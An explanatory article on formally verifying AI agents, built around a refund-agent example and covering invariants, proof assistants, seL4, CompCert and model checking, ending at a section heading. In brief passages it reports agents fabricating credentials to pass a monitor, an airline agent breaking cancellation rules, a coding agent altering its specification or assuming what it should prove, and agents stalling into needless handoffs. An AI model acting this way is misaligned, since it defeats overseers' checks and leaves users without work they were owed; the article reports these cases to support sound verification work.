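# Manual proof and automated verification of AI agents: what each can guarantee

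## What it means to prove an agent correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. Robert Floyd published a method for proving properties of programs in 1967. While testing tries a program on some cases, a proof covers every case that its assumptions admit, including cases nobody thought of trying. AI agents are a new and awkward subject for these methods because the part of the agent that decides what to do was produced by training on data, not written by a person.

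An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and carries it out. In most current agents, a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) chooses the actions, and ordinary software called the harness does the rest. The harness gives the model a set of tools (functions the model can call, such as a database search), holds the memory and permissions, and runs the loop that turns the model's output into actions. Everything outside the model and harness is the environment, including users, databases, payment services and the hardware the agent runs on.

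What a proof is about depends on where one draws these lines. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory, and the United Nations University concludes that evaluating a model alone is insufficient for judging a deployed agent. Likewise, proving a property of the model's weights does not by itself prove it of the agent. Usefully, some properties of the agent can be proved without any facts about the weights.

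### The refund agent

A small example will serve throughout. An online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. A language model talks to the customer and chooses among three tools:

- `look_up_order(o)` returns the price paid for order o and the amount refunded on it so far.
- `verify_identity(o)` compares the details the user has given with the shop's record of the customer who placed order o, and returns true or false.
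- `issue_refund(o, m)` pays m cents on order o, with m at least 1, to an account the user has named.

The shop has two rules.

**Rule 1.** The agent issues no refund on an order before it has verified the customer's identity.

**Rule 2.** The refunds on an order never total more than the price paid.

Any support manager could write these rules down in a minute, but they leave open whether a successful identity check on one order counts for another and whether the price includes shipping. A person following the rules would settle these points as they came up, but a proof needs the answers in advance. Here a check counts only for the order it concerns and lasts until the conversation ends, and the price is the full amount charged, including any shipping.

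### The shape of a correctness claim

A claim of correctness is a claim that a given system satisfies a given specification in a given model of its environment. If any of the three changes, the claim changes too and needs a different proof.

Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, defines a behavioural property as a condition that a single execution either meets or fails. He counts a program as correct only if every possible execution satisfies the desired properties. He concedes that this may seem unreasonably strong, and would be happy with a program that does the right thing 99.99% of the time. Extensive testing can achieve that for many programs, but usually not for concurrent ones, whose parts run at the same time and can interleave in so many ways that testing covers only a tiny fraction of them.

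Agents also vary from run to run, because a language model given the same prompt twice may produce two different sequences of tool calls. One response, discussed in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), is to weaken the claim to a probability, for instance that the agent reads data without authentication in fewer than 1% of runs. The other is to keep the strict claim and treat every call the model could make as a possible next step. Both refund rules are strict claims, so a shop that overpays on even one order in a thousand has broken Rule 2.

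To state the rules exactly, one needs a record of what an execution did. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that verifies an agent's plan before the agent acts, and they use a trace: the list of tool calls in order, each with its arguments and its result. For an $80 order, a trace might consist of a lookup, an identity check that returns true, a refund of $50 and a refund of $30. Their airline rules, such as the rule that a check for flights already flown must precede every cancellation, are logical formulas over traces, and Rule 1 fits the same pattern:

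`∀ c : issue_refund. ∃ c′ : verify_identity. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.order = c.order ∧ c′.result = true`

In words: for every call c to `issue_refund` there is a call c′ to `verify_identity` that came earlier (the sign ≺), concerned the same order and returned true. For Rule 2, let refunded(o, n) stand for the total refunded on order o after the first n calls of the trace, and paid(o) for the price:

`∀ o. ∀ n. refunded(o, n) ≤ paid(o)`

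The remaining part is the environment model, which for the refund agent contains at least these assumptions: a conversation starts with nothing refunded and no identity verified; the price of an order stays fixed, and `look_up_order` reports it correctly; `issue_refund` pays the amount requested, once; and nobody else pays refunds on the same orders in the meantime. The last assumption is easy to overlook. Two copies of the agent could each see $80 available and each pay it, and a proof that considered only one copy would still be valid while the shop lost money. The first assumption can also fail. If customers can return a week later with a second request, the model has to allow an order that already carries a partial refund.

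The model should include no assumptions about the user, however, since any text may arrive. Lamport recommends assuming as little as necessary about the environment and adds that its unanticipated behaviour is a serious source of errors. Once the assumptions are written down, the engineers know which questions to ask about the database or the payment service.

### Safety, liveness and invariants

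Both rules forbid something. A customer would probably also want a promise that a justified refund arrives. Because these two kinds of requirement behave so differently in proofs, Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave them separate names, safety and liveness. Safety concerns what a program is allowed to do (informally, nothing bad happens), and liveness concerns what it must eventually do (something good eventually happens). They generalise two things Floyd had proved about programs, that a program gives the right answer if it stops and that it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that these needed generalising because few of the algorithms he was writing were supposed to stop.

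Formally, an execution satisfies a safety property exactly when every finite beginning of it does. A violation therefore happens at a specific step. If the agent refunds $50 and then $40 on the $80 order, the second refund breaks Rule 2, and nothing that follows can repair it. A property is a liveness property when every finite beginning can be continued into an execution that satisfies it. "Every justified claim eventually leads to a refund" is a liveness property because the refund can still come, however long the customer has waited. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in 1985 that every property of single executions is a safety property combined with a liveness property, so these two kinds are enough to specify any such property.

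A promise to pay a refund eventually is worth proving in practice, although no finite wait can break it and Lamport grants that it is worthless in theory. It is easier to prove than a time limit, and it rules out programs that never finish, which would miss any deadline. A shop that wants to promise more can guarantee the refund within 14 days. That is a safety property, because the shop has broken the promise once 14 days pass without a refund.

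The difference also determines what software can enforce while the agent runs. A runtime monitor, a program that inspects each call before it takes effect, can block a call that would break a safety rule, but it has nothing to block when the agent fails to make a required call. He and colleagues encountered this limit with a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A filter that judged one action at a time could stop a write that no read had preceded, but it could not make the later read happen. Their system checks the plan for the required follow-up before execution and checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

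Most proofs of safety rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor is Lamport's example. Start with the numbers 12 and 16 and keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal: (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4), (4, 4). The numbers change, but their greatest common divisor is 4 at every stage, so when they meet they must both be 4. The invariant explains why the method works, and it replaces a claim about entire executions, however long, with a check of the starting state and of one arbitrary step. (Lamport calls such a condition an inductive invariant, and uses the bare word for anything true in every state of every execution.)

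Rule 2 already has the right form, a condition on the current state: refunded(o) ≤ paid(o). Rule 1 concerns the order of events, which a single state does not show. The remedy is to add a variable that records the relevant piece of the past, and Lamport notes that this trick can turn any safety property into an invariant. Let verified(o) start as false and become true when `verify_identity(o)` returns true. Rule 1 then becomes:

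`refunded(o) > 0 ⇒ verified(o)`

Whether every step preserves the two conditions depends on what the harness does when the model calls `issue_refund`.

### Two hard cases

An agent that refuses every request can be proved correct even though it is useless. Rule 1 holds because it constrains only calls to `issue_refund`, and the agent's traces contain none. Rule 2 holds because the refunded total stays at zero.

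Safety properties generally have this weakness, because a program that does nothing satisfies most of them, and real agents drift towards doing nothing. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails on simulated retail tasks. In one, a customer wanted to exchange an item. The agent found the customer, order and product in eleven tool calls, several of them redundant, and then handed the conversation to a human. Across the tasks that required a change to the shop's records, it made the expected change in only 57%.

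An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by reaching the expected outcome while breaking a rule. An airline agent in the same experiments upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it and another reservation without checking whether any flight had already been flown. It received full credit on the benchmark because the cancellations were the expected outcome. He and colleagues therefore score conformance and utility separately. Conformance means that the trace obeys every rule, while utility is a condition on the final state of the environment, such as the reservation being cancelled. Their system reached 100% conformance on 207 tasks with each of four models, and the share of tasks completed ranged from 9.3% to 90.4%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Full conformance is expected from a system that blocks every call that would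 break a rule, but the completion rates are measurements that the method does not guarantee.

The refund agent could also have a liveness requirement: if the customer has passed the identity check and the claim is valid, a refund eventually follows. This rules out an agent that always refuses, but it is much harder to prove. A harness can enforce the two rules whatever the model chooses, while the liveness requirement holds only if the model at some point chooses to issue the refund, so proving it means proving something about a trained network.

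In the other hard case, a thief who has a customer's name, address and order number asks the shop for a refund to a new account. The details match the record, so `verify_identity` returns true and the agent pays out $80. Both formulas hold on this trace. Such identity checks can be weak in practice. In the retail exchange described above, the agent looked up its user by name and zip code, which many people besides the customer may know.

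The shop cares about who the user is, but Rule 1 refers to the result of a tool that measures whether the user knows certain details. This differs from an ordinary specification error because the formula itself was written correctly. If the environment model assumes that `verify_identity` returns true only for the real customer, the proof yields the stronger conclusion that no refund goes to an impostor, but only for a world in which impostors fail the check. Without that assumption, the proof also holds when a thief passes the check, but its conclusion is only about what the tool returned. A better identity check would help the customer whose details the thief holds, but neither version of the proof does.

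The agent itself can also be the deceiver. Dantas and colleagues report an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which a monitor intercepted 94% of the individually unsafe actions of tool-using agents, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked from acting directly, the agents made up credentials to get past the check. The figures come from one study on one benchmark, but the fabrication is a reason to ask, for any verification rule, where the details being verified came from.

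### Who states, who finds, who checks

To prove something, a person must state the claim, and a person or a program must find an argument for it and check that the argument holds. Verification methods differ mainly in who or what does each of these jobs. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) arranges the computer-assisted methods on a spectrum. It runs from fully automatic methods, which are limited in the properties they can prove and the programs they can handle, to formal proofs, which can establish anything mathematics can, provided that someone does the work.

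| Method | States the claim | Finds the argument | Checks the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-and-paper proof | A person | A person | Other people, by reading |
| Proof assistant | A person, in a formal language | A person, with some automation | A small program, the kernel |
| Model checking | A person, who also describes the system formally | A program, by exploring the reachable states | The same program |
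| AI-written proof | A person, often from an AI draft | An AI model | The kernel of a proof assistant |

Every row of the left-hand column involves a person. AI can draft a specification, but only people can confirm that it expresses what they want, and they have to keep confirming it. Spiwack wrote the specifications for a small logic solver and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to a coding agent. The main invariant took about 50 lines, and the first attempt was incomplete. The agent sometimes altered the specification, or assumed as an axiom a statement it was supposed to prove. Because a kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, Spiwack advises keeping the important statements separate from the proof text, so that changes to them are easy to notice.

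A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every question in its class, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a language model had up to eight retries to produce a plan that an automatic verifier would accept. It succeeded in 38 of 60 attempts when it had to write each plan whole, and in 65 of 68 when it could assemble plans from parts already verified. A rejected plan was not necessarily bad, because some failures were syntax errors and the underlying provers do not always reach an answer. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, and that also captured what people meant by their rules without making the agent less useful.

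Even a sound proof depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the conclusion to hold but that the proof does not establish. For the refund agent, this includes the environment model, the two formulas, the program or person that checked the argument, and the match between the harness in the proof and the harness the shop runs. Some of these can be checked while the agent runs. He and colleagues assume that each tool meets its contract, and their system aborts the run if a result breaks the contract, because the verification of the plan no longer applies after that point.

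### What no algorithm can decide

No single program can decide, for every agent and every rule, whether the agent follows the rule. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The refund agent shows why no algorithm can correctly judge every agent against Rule 1. For any program P, we can build an agent that first runs P and then, if P finishes, issues a refund without checking anyone's identity. This agent breaks Rule 1 exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could judge every agent against Rule 1 could therefore also determine, for every program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

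Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so searching all of them would settle any question of this kind, but there are too many to search. Dantas and colleagues estimate that a language model chooses from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) at each step, so a ten-token reply can take about 10^50 forms.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a person may well find a proof that a particular program is correct. Checking a finished formal proof is mechanical and always terminates, so one can require programs to come with proofs. Automatic tools can answer "don't know" in some cases or accept only programs of a restricted form. For example, He and colleagues reject every plan that contains a loop.

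Engineers also choose what they build, so they can put a harness between P and the payment service to block any refund on an order for which the harness has no record of a successful identity check. Rule 1 then holds whether or not P finishes, so nobody needs to determine whether it does.

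## Proofs that people write

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits the first handwritten proofs of program correctness, in the late 1940s, to Alan Turing and John von Neumann. They used the method that Floyd later put into general form. The prover attaches conditions to chosen points in the program and shows that whenever one condition holds, the next will hold when the program reaches it. A proof about the refund agent needs only one condition, at the top of the loop where the harness waits for the model's next call.

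### The refund gate on paper

Suppose the shop puts a gate in the harness, between the model and the payment service. For each order o the harness now keeps refunded(o) and verified(o) as records of its own. When the model calls `issue_refund(o, m)`, the gate evaluates this condition:

`verified(o) ∧ refunded(o) + m ≤ paid(o)`

If the condition is true, the harness pays the m cents and adds m to refunded(o). Otherwise it pays nothing, leaves its records unchanged and returns an error to the model. During a conversation, only a successful identity check on o changes verified(o), and `look_up_order` changes neither record.

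The claim to prove is that after any number n of calls, every order o satisfies the invariant:

`refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) ∧ (refunded(o) > 0 ⇒ verified(o))`

The proof is by induction on n: check the starting state, then one arbitrary call.

Before the first call, every refunded(o) is 0. The first half holds because prices are never negative. The second half holds because it applies only to orders that have had a refund, and there are none yet.

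Now assume that the claim holds after n calls, and let the model make any call whatever.

- A lookup changes neither record.
- An identity check can turn verified(o) from false to true, which cannot make either half false.
- A refund that the gate blocks changes nothing.
- A refund that the gate allows raises refunded(o) by m. The gate has just confirmed that the new total is at most paid(o) and that verified(o) is true, so both halves hold for o. The records of all other orders stay as they were.

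Rule 2 is the first half of the claim. Rule 1 concerns the order of events, so proving it takes one more step. After a refund on o, refunded(o) is above zero, since the smallest refund is one cent, so verified(o) is true. Paying a refund does not change verified(o), so it was already true before the payment. Only a successful identity check on o could have made it true.

The proof holds for any amounts, any number of orders and any length of conversation. It also holds however the model picks its calls, so the shop could replace the model and keep the proof. A customer who tricks the model may change which call comes next, but that call still falls under one of the four cases.

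However, paper proofs leave the meaning of the symbols to the reader, so mistakes about that meaning can go unnoticed. In the proof above, the plus sign means addition of whole numbers. In many programming languages, a 32-bit integer that grows past 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. If the shop has already refunded $50 on an $80 order and the model outputs a request for another 2,147,483,647 cents, the sum wraps to about minus two billion. That is less than the 8,000 cents paid, so the gate approves a refund of more than $21 million. Testing `m ≤ paid(o) − refunded(o)` instead prevents the wrapping, because the invariant guarantees that this subtraction never gives a negative result.

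### Working with a proof assistant

A person using a proof assistant has to specify which kind of addition they mean. These tools took decades to become practical. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) recalls verifying an algorithm in the mid-1980s using a proof with 36 inductions, which seemed big at the time. The tool had no negative numbers or decimal notation, so its users could not write 2+2=4.

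To prove the refund gate in a modern assistant, a person first writes definitions of orders, calls and the gate in the tool's formal language, and then states the theorem. The tool displays the theorem as an open goal. The person types commands called tactics, each of which reduces a goal to simpler ones. "Use induction on the list of calls" produces two goals, and "consider each kind of call" splits the second of them again. For the refund that the gate allows, the display might then look like this:

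```
h1 : refunded o ≤ paid o
h2 : verified o = true
h3 : refunded o + m ≤ paid o
⊢ refunded o + m ≤ paid o
```

The lines marked h are known facts, and the line after ⊢ is what remains to prove. Here h3 is exactly the goal, so one command proves it. If the programmer had forgotten the identity test, h2 would be missing, and the person writing the proof would eventually have to prove `verified o = true` with no fact to derive it from. A goal that nobody can prove often points to the bug.

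Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes how proofs are built and checked in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. Some tactics prove whole classes of arithmetic goals automatically, but the user enters most of a proof in small steps. As the user works, Coq builds a complete proof object, which its small kernel re-checks from scratch. A faulty tactic can therefore waste the user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, unless the kernel has a bug.

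Finding the right invariant is usually the hard part. Suppose the harness saves a database query by testing seen(o), the total that `look_up_order` last returned, instead of refunded(o). The gate's test no longer implies Rule 2. To repair the proof, the person has to add another invariant, seen(o) = refunded(o), and show that every call preserves it. Paying a refund breaks this invariant, because refunded(o) rises and seen(o) does not. This is an actual bug in the harness, since after one lookup on the $80 order, the model could pay out $50 twice. If the harness updates both numbers together, the invariant holds and the proof succeeds.

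Proving theorems is only part of the work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, lists four other tasks: deciding which concepts a theory needs, expressing them in the tool's language, breaking large theorems into lemmas, and working out why the tool has rejected something. A choice made in one task can cause problems in another. In one project, a theorem about a function turned out to be false because of a data type chosen much earlier, and correcting that choice meant rewriting several definitions and proofs.

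### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects published in 2009 showed that people could write proofs for practical software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware (it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. The figures come from Leroy and from *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009).

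| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler | About 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and generated proofs | About 32,000 lines of Coq |
| Effort | About 20 person-years for the proof, 11 of them specific to seL4 | About 3 person-years for compiler and proof |
| Assumed correct in 2009 | C compiler, assembler code, start-up code, cache handling, hardware | Formal definitions of both languages, parser, assembler, linker, Coq and the tools that turn Coq code into a running program |

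The seL4 theorem is a refinement result, meaning that an abstract specification allows everything the C code does. Klein and colleagues put a more detailed specification between the two and proved the result in two stages. At each stage, they defined a relation between the states of the more detailed system and those of the more abstract one. They then applied the induction used for the refund gate to pairs of related states, showing that every step of the more detailed system has a matching step in the more abstract one that keeps the states related.

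The levels differ in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any program that is ready to run. In the detailed version, it searches a set of priority queues. These queues duplicate information stored elsewhere in the system, so the team had to prove that the copies always agree, as with seen(o) and refunded(o). The team proved more than 150 invariants in all, which took about 80% of the effort in the first stage.

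The proof makes no assumptions about the programs that run on top of seL4. They may change any memory they have access to, in any way, so the proof covers users who are "benign, buggy, or malicious". The refund proof also makes no assumptions about the language model. Because a half-finished operation can temporarily break an invariant, Klein and colleagues also had to keep events from interleaving. They ran the kernel on one processor and accepted interrupts only at a few chosen points. The refund gate likewise has to finish one refund before it tests the next.

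By the time the team began verifying the C code, student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects. Verification revealed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, though many were serious enough to crash the system or open a security hole. For instance, the code compared a value with the wrong "no interrupt" signal.

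Since 2009, the seL4 proofs have come to depend on fewer assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a proof that the binary code correctly implements the C program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The paper also reports proofs that seL4 enforces its access controls, and proofs about how information can flow between programs.

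CompCert's theorem covers every program that it compiles. If the source program has a well-defined behaviour, the compiled code has the same behaviour, including the full trace of its calls to the operating system. If the shop writes its gate in C and proves that the source code obeys both rules, the theorem therefore guarantees that the code the processor runs obeys them too, with no new proof about the gate. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, and he leaves usefulness to ordinary testing. On a small set of benchmarks, CompCert's code ran 12% slower than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's second optimisation level.

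Leroy verified CompCert's register allocation indirectly. This step assigns a program's many variables to the processor's few registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share one. The algorithm that finds a good assignment is hard to prove correct, but a finished assignment is easy to check. CompCert therefore runs the search as unverified code and passes each result to a small verified checker, which aborts the compilation if the assignment is wrong. The refund harness uses the same design, with the language model in place of the unverified search.

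The 2009 version produced code only for PowerPC processors. Lecture slides from IRISA, a French computer science institute, list several processor families, including ARM.

### Bugs in verified systems

Verified systems can still fail in use. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for failures in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers and came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications for hidden assumptions. They also tested the servers under duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious system errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

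They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four comparable unverified systems, at least one in each.

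Most of the shim bugs broke one of the proof's assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can deliver a packet twice, and a repeated old update could overwrite newer data. The refund agent could fail in the same way, because its environment model assumes that `issue_refund` pays once. If the connection to the payment service repeats a message after a timeout, the customer may receive $80 twice while the harness records it once, even though the proof about the gate would still be valid.

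The other bugs show how a check can pass without establishing what people think it does. IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's build tool also stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it could miss a report that the prover had crashed and then accept any program, including one that asserted a false statement.

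Fonseca and colleagues attribute the clean record of the verified parts to redundancy. A programming error there survives only if a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer can crash a server. The study covered only three prototypes and excluded faults in the operating system and hardware. It still gives the shop a good idea of where to test. The 16 faults it found were in interface code, typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit aimed at that code detected 13 of them.

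Compilers show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) reports that researchers found CompCert's bugs in its unverified parts.

### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail because it lacked the social process that makes mathematics reliable. They saw a mathematician's proof as a message to other mathematicians. Colleagues hear it at a blackboard and referees read it. If it survives, others restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and errors come to light along the way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before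 Percy Heawood found the flaw. They thought nobody would examine a program's verification this way. A 300-line program might come with 20,000 lines of verification, tedious and without an interesting idea, and people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, answer that machines should check long chains of simple steps. They quote W. D. Maurer's 1979 comparison with compilers, whose machine code nobody reads either. The social process also has limits. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, the referees worked on it for three years and concluded that they believed it but could not fully check it. Hales then began a project to verify it with proof assistants.

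This reply seems right about the proofs, but it does not extend to the specifications. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that people's wishes for a program are informal, so the step from those wishes to a formal statement must be informal too. Maurer accepted this, and held that a correctness proof has a formal part and an informal part, neither of which is valid without the other. The informal part still needs human readers. For instance, IronFleet's verifier accepted a specification that allowed duplicate execution. The developers knew about this and did not count it as a bug, because their notion of correctness did not rule it out. Fonseca and colleagues did count it, because applications generally expect each request to take effect exactly once. Mathematicians argue over definitions in the same way. Reading a specification closely enough to argue about it is at least feasible.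 Klein and colleagues reported that their abstract specification was a third of the size of the C code, and it uses simpler concepts.

De Millo and colleagues also declared it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real-world work. seL4 and CompCert have refuted that. Lamport, who answered the paper in a 1979 letter to the editor, later wrote that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions, and that it compared sensible engineers with only the most naive advocates of verification. Lipton, who co-wrote the paper, has since admitted to mixed feelings about it in *a polemical overreach* (2019), but he agrees with an editor's remark that formal verification of large software systems is still rare.

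### The objection that machines are physical

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program verification*. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause of physical effects, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical object will do. On this view, verification cannot guarantee complete reliability, even in theory.

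Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that Fetzer was attacking a straw man. They said that verification research did not aim at an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many papers in the field stated the limits of verification carefully. Fetzer answered in the same issue that C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had claimed just such a guarantee. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is never conclusive.

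This distinction leaves little disagreement. Paulson compares verification with physics, where people also prove theorems about mathematical models and use them to predict what real objects will do. Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon, although they fail for electrons. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the unverified configurations, the timing, how seL4 works with other software, and whether its functions do what users expect.

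By Fetzer's argument, a memory fault in the refund agent could flip verified(o) from false to true, and no proof about the gate would prevent the payment. The proof shows that the agent obeys both rules if the machine executes the gate as written and the other assumptions hold. A shop worried about memory faults can buy error-correcting memory, and it should also keep any spending limits its payment provider offers. De Millo and colleagues warned that designers who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, which makes the damage worse when it does fail.

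### What human proof does well and badly

Human proof works best on unbounded systems. The induction over the refund agent's calls uses the same four cases whether a conversation has ten calls or ten million.

People can also prove one general theorem in place of many particular ones. If a condition P holds at the start, and a harness carries out a call only when P will still hold afterwards, then P always holds, whatever the tools and whichever model makes the calls. The proof is the induction above without the details of refunds, so it also applies to an agent that books flights. The hard part in each case is showing that the harness correctly predicts what a call will do.

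A good proof also helps readers understand why its conclusion holds. Anyone who has followed the argument about seen(o) knows why the harness must update two numbers together, and will remember it when changing the code. Spiwack, who left the proofs about a logic solver to an AI agent, did not get this benefit. When a proof took a long time, he could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly designed, so he could not help.

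The main drawback is the amount of skilled labor these proofs take. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and programming seL4. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar project to take about 6 person-years if it reused their tools and libraries. Few people can do the work, and Galois notes that their time is very expensive.

Proofs also take work to maintain when the code changes. seL4's proof could be updated, although De Millo and colleagues had doubted that a verification would carry over even to a program that differed by one line. The effort depended on which invariants a change affected. Local optimisations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and program and less than a week to prove. But a new mechanism for replying to messages, which made up less than 5% of the code, broke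 assumptions throughout the system, and re-verifying it took about one person-year.

A small change to the refund agent can have the same effect. Suppose the shop starts letting customers come back a week later with a second request. The new conversation begins with $50 already refunded on the order and verified(o) false, so the invariant fails before the model makes any calls. The agent has broken no rule, and the gate's test can stay as it is. But the proof now needs a new variable for the amount refunded in the current conversation, a restated invariant for Rule 1, and another case for the transition between conversations. Someone who understands the old proof has to make those changes before the shop can rely on the proof again.

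## Verification that runs automatically

When code changes, people have to repair a handwritten proof, but they can rerun an automatic verifier. If the code is wrong, the verifier can often produce an example of the failure. The verifier may also run out of time or reject a correct program. There are four families of verifiers, which differ in how often this happens and in what their answers mean. They are model checkers, solver-based program verifiers, abstract interpreters and probabilistic model checkers.

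### Model checking

Suppose a programmer writes a faulty refund gate that compares each refund with the price but ignores earlier refunds:

`verified(o) ∧ m ≤ paid(o)`

To check the gate, an engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them. For a single $100 order with refunds in multiples of $10, a state consists of two values: whether the customer has passed the identity check and how much the shop has refunded. As in the paper proof, the language model may make any call at any time.

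An explicit-state model checker keeps a list of states, which at first contains only the initial one (not verified, $0 refunded). It takes a state from the list, computes every state that one call could lead to, and adds the new ones. It stops when it finds a state that breaks the rule or when it has explored the whole list. For the faulty gate and Rule 2, it returns a trace such as this:

```
verify_identity → true     $0 refunded
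issue_refund 60            $60 refunded
issue_refund 60            $120 refunded
```

The gate allows both refunds because 60 is less than 100 each time. The programmer can replay the trace and see the bug without reading a proof.

With the correct gate, the search ends after 12 states, one before the identity check with nothing refunded and eleven after it with refund totals from $0 to $100. All 12 states satisfy both rules, so the "yes" is a proof, but only for a $100 order, refunds in multiples of $10, and the system as the engineer described it. A "no" comes with a trace that breaks a rule in that description, but the real harness might be unable to produce that trace if the description allows steps that the harness does not.

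A timeout does not show whether a rule holds, and it can happen even when a person can easily see the answer. The faulty gate still satisfies Rule 1, because it never pays before an identity check. But an explicit search for a violation would never finish, because the refunded total can grow without limit and each new total is a new state.

### State explosion

Suppose a customer has ten $100 orders and the shop lets one identity check cover all of them. There is still one state before the check. After it, each order can have any of 11 totals, regardless of the others, so the number of reachable states is 1 + 11^10, or about 26 billion. (With a separate check for each order, it would be 12^10, or about 62 billion.) A checker that explores a million states per second would need about seven hours for ten orders and about 21 million years for twenty.

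This exponential growth, known as state explosion, is the fundamental difficulty of model checking, according to *MCMAS*, in which Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) describe their model checker of the same name. One of their tests is the 100 prisoners puzzle, in which prisoners who can communicate only through a light in an interrogation room must work out when all of them have been there. MCMAS confirmed the solution for five prisoners in 0.4 seconds but needed almost two hours for 25.

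Engineers can reduce the problem in several ways, one of which is to use symmetry. The ten orders have the same price and follow the same rules, so it does not matter which of them has had $60 refunded. If the checker records only how many orders have each refund total, 184,757 states remain.

Abstraction goes further by leaving out whatever does not affect the property. Rule 2 concerns one order at a time, and refunds on other orders do not change that order's total. The engineer can therefore model one order, with 12 states, and the result holds for any number of orders. This works only while the orders do not affect each other. If the shop adds a daily limit on refunds across all orders, the model also has to include the day's refund total.

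A symbolic model checker describes sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. For the correct gate, the reachable states are those in which either nobody has passed the check and every total is 0, or the customer has passed and every total is between 0 and 100. Adding an order multiplies the number of states by about 11 but lengthens this description only slightly. MCMAS stores such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on single bits in which identical parts are stored only once.

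The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the tests. Lomuscio and colleagues ran a horse-racing puzzle with 40 horses in 224 seconds using one ordering, while another ordering exceeded their 24-hour limit. Even with the faster ordering, 35 horses took over 40 minutes, because the 40-horse model had a more regular structure. It is therefore hard to predict a symbolic checker's running time from the number of states.

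Bounded model checking looks only at runs of up to k steps. The tool writes the claim that some such run breaks the rule as a single formula and gives it to a solver. For the faulty gate, an identity check followed by refunds m₁ and m₂ gives:

`10 ≤ m₁ ≤ 100 ∧ 10 ≤ m₂ ≤ 100 ∧ m₁ + m₂ > 100`

Setting both refunds to 60 satisfies the formula, so the solver has found the bug. With k = 2, however, the faulty gate passes because overpaying takes three calls. A pass from a bounded checker therefore means only that no violation exists within k steps. Any violation it finds is as conclusive as one found by a full search, and if the checker times out, its results for smaller values of k remain valid.

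### Agents with readable rules

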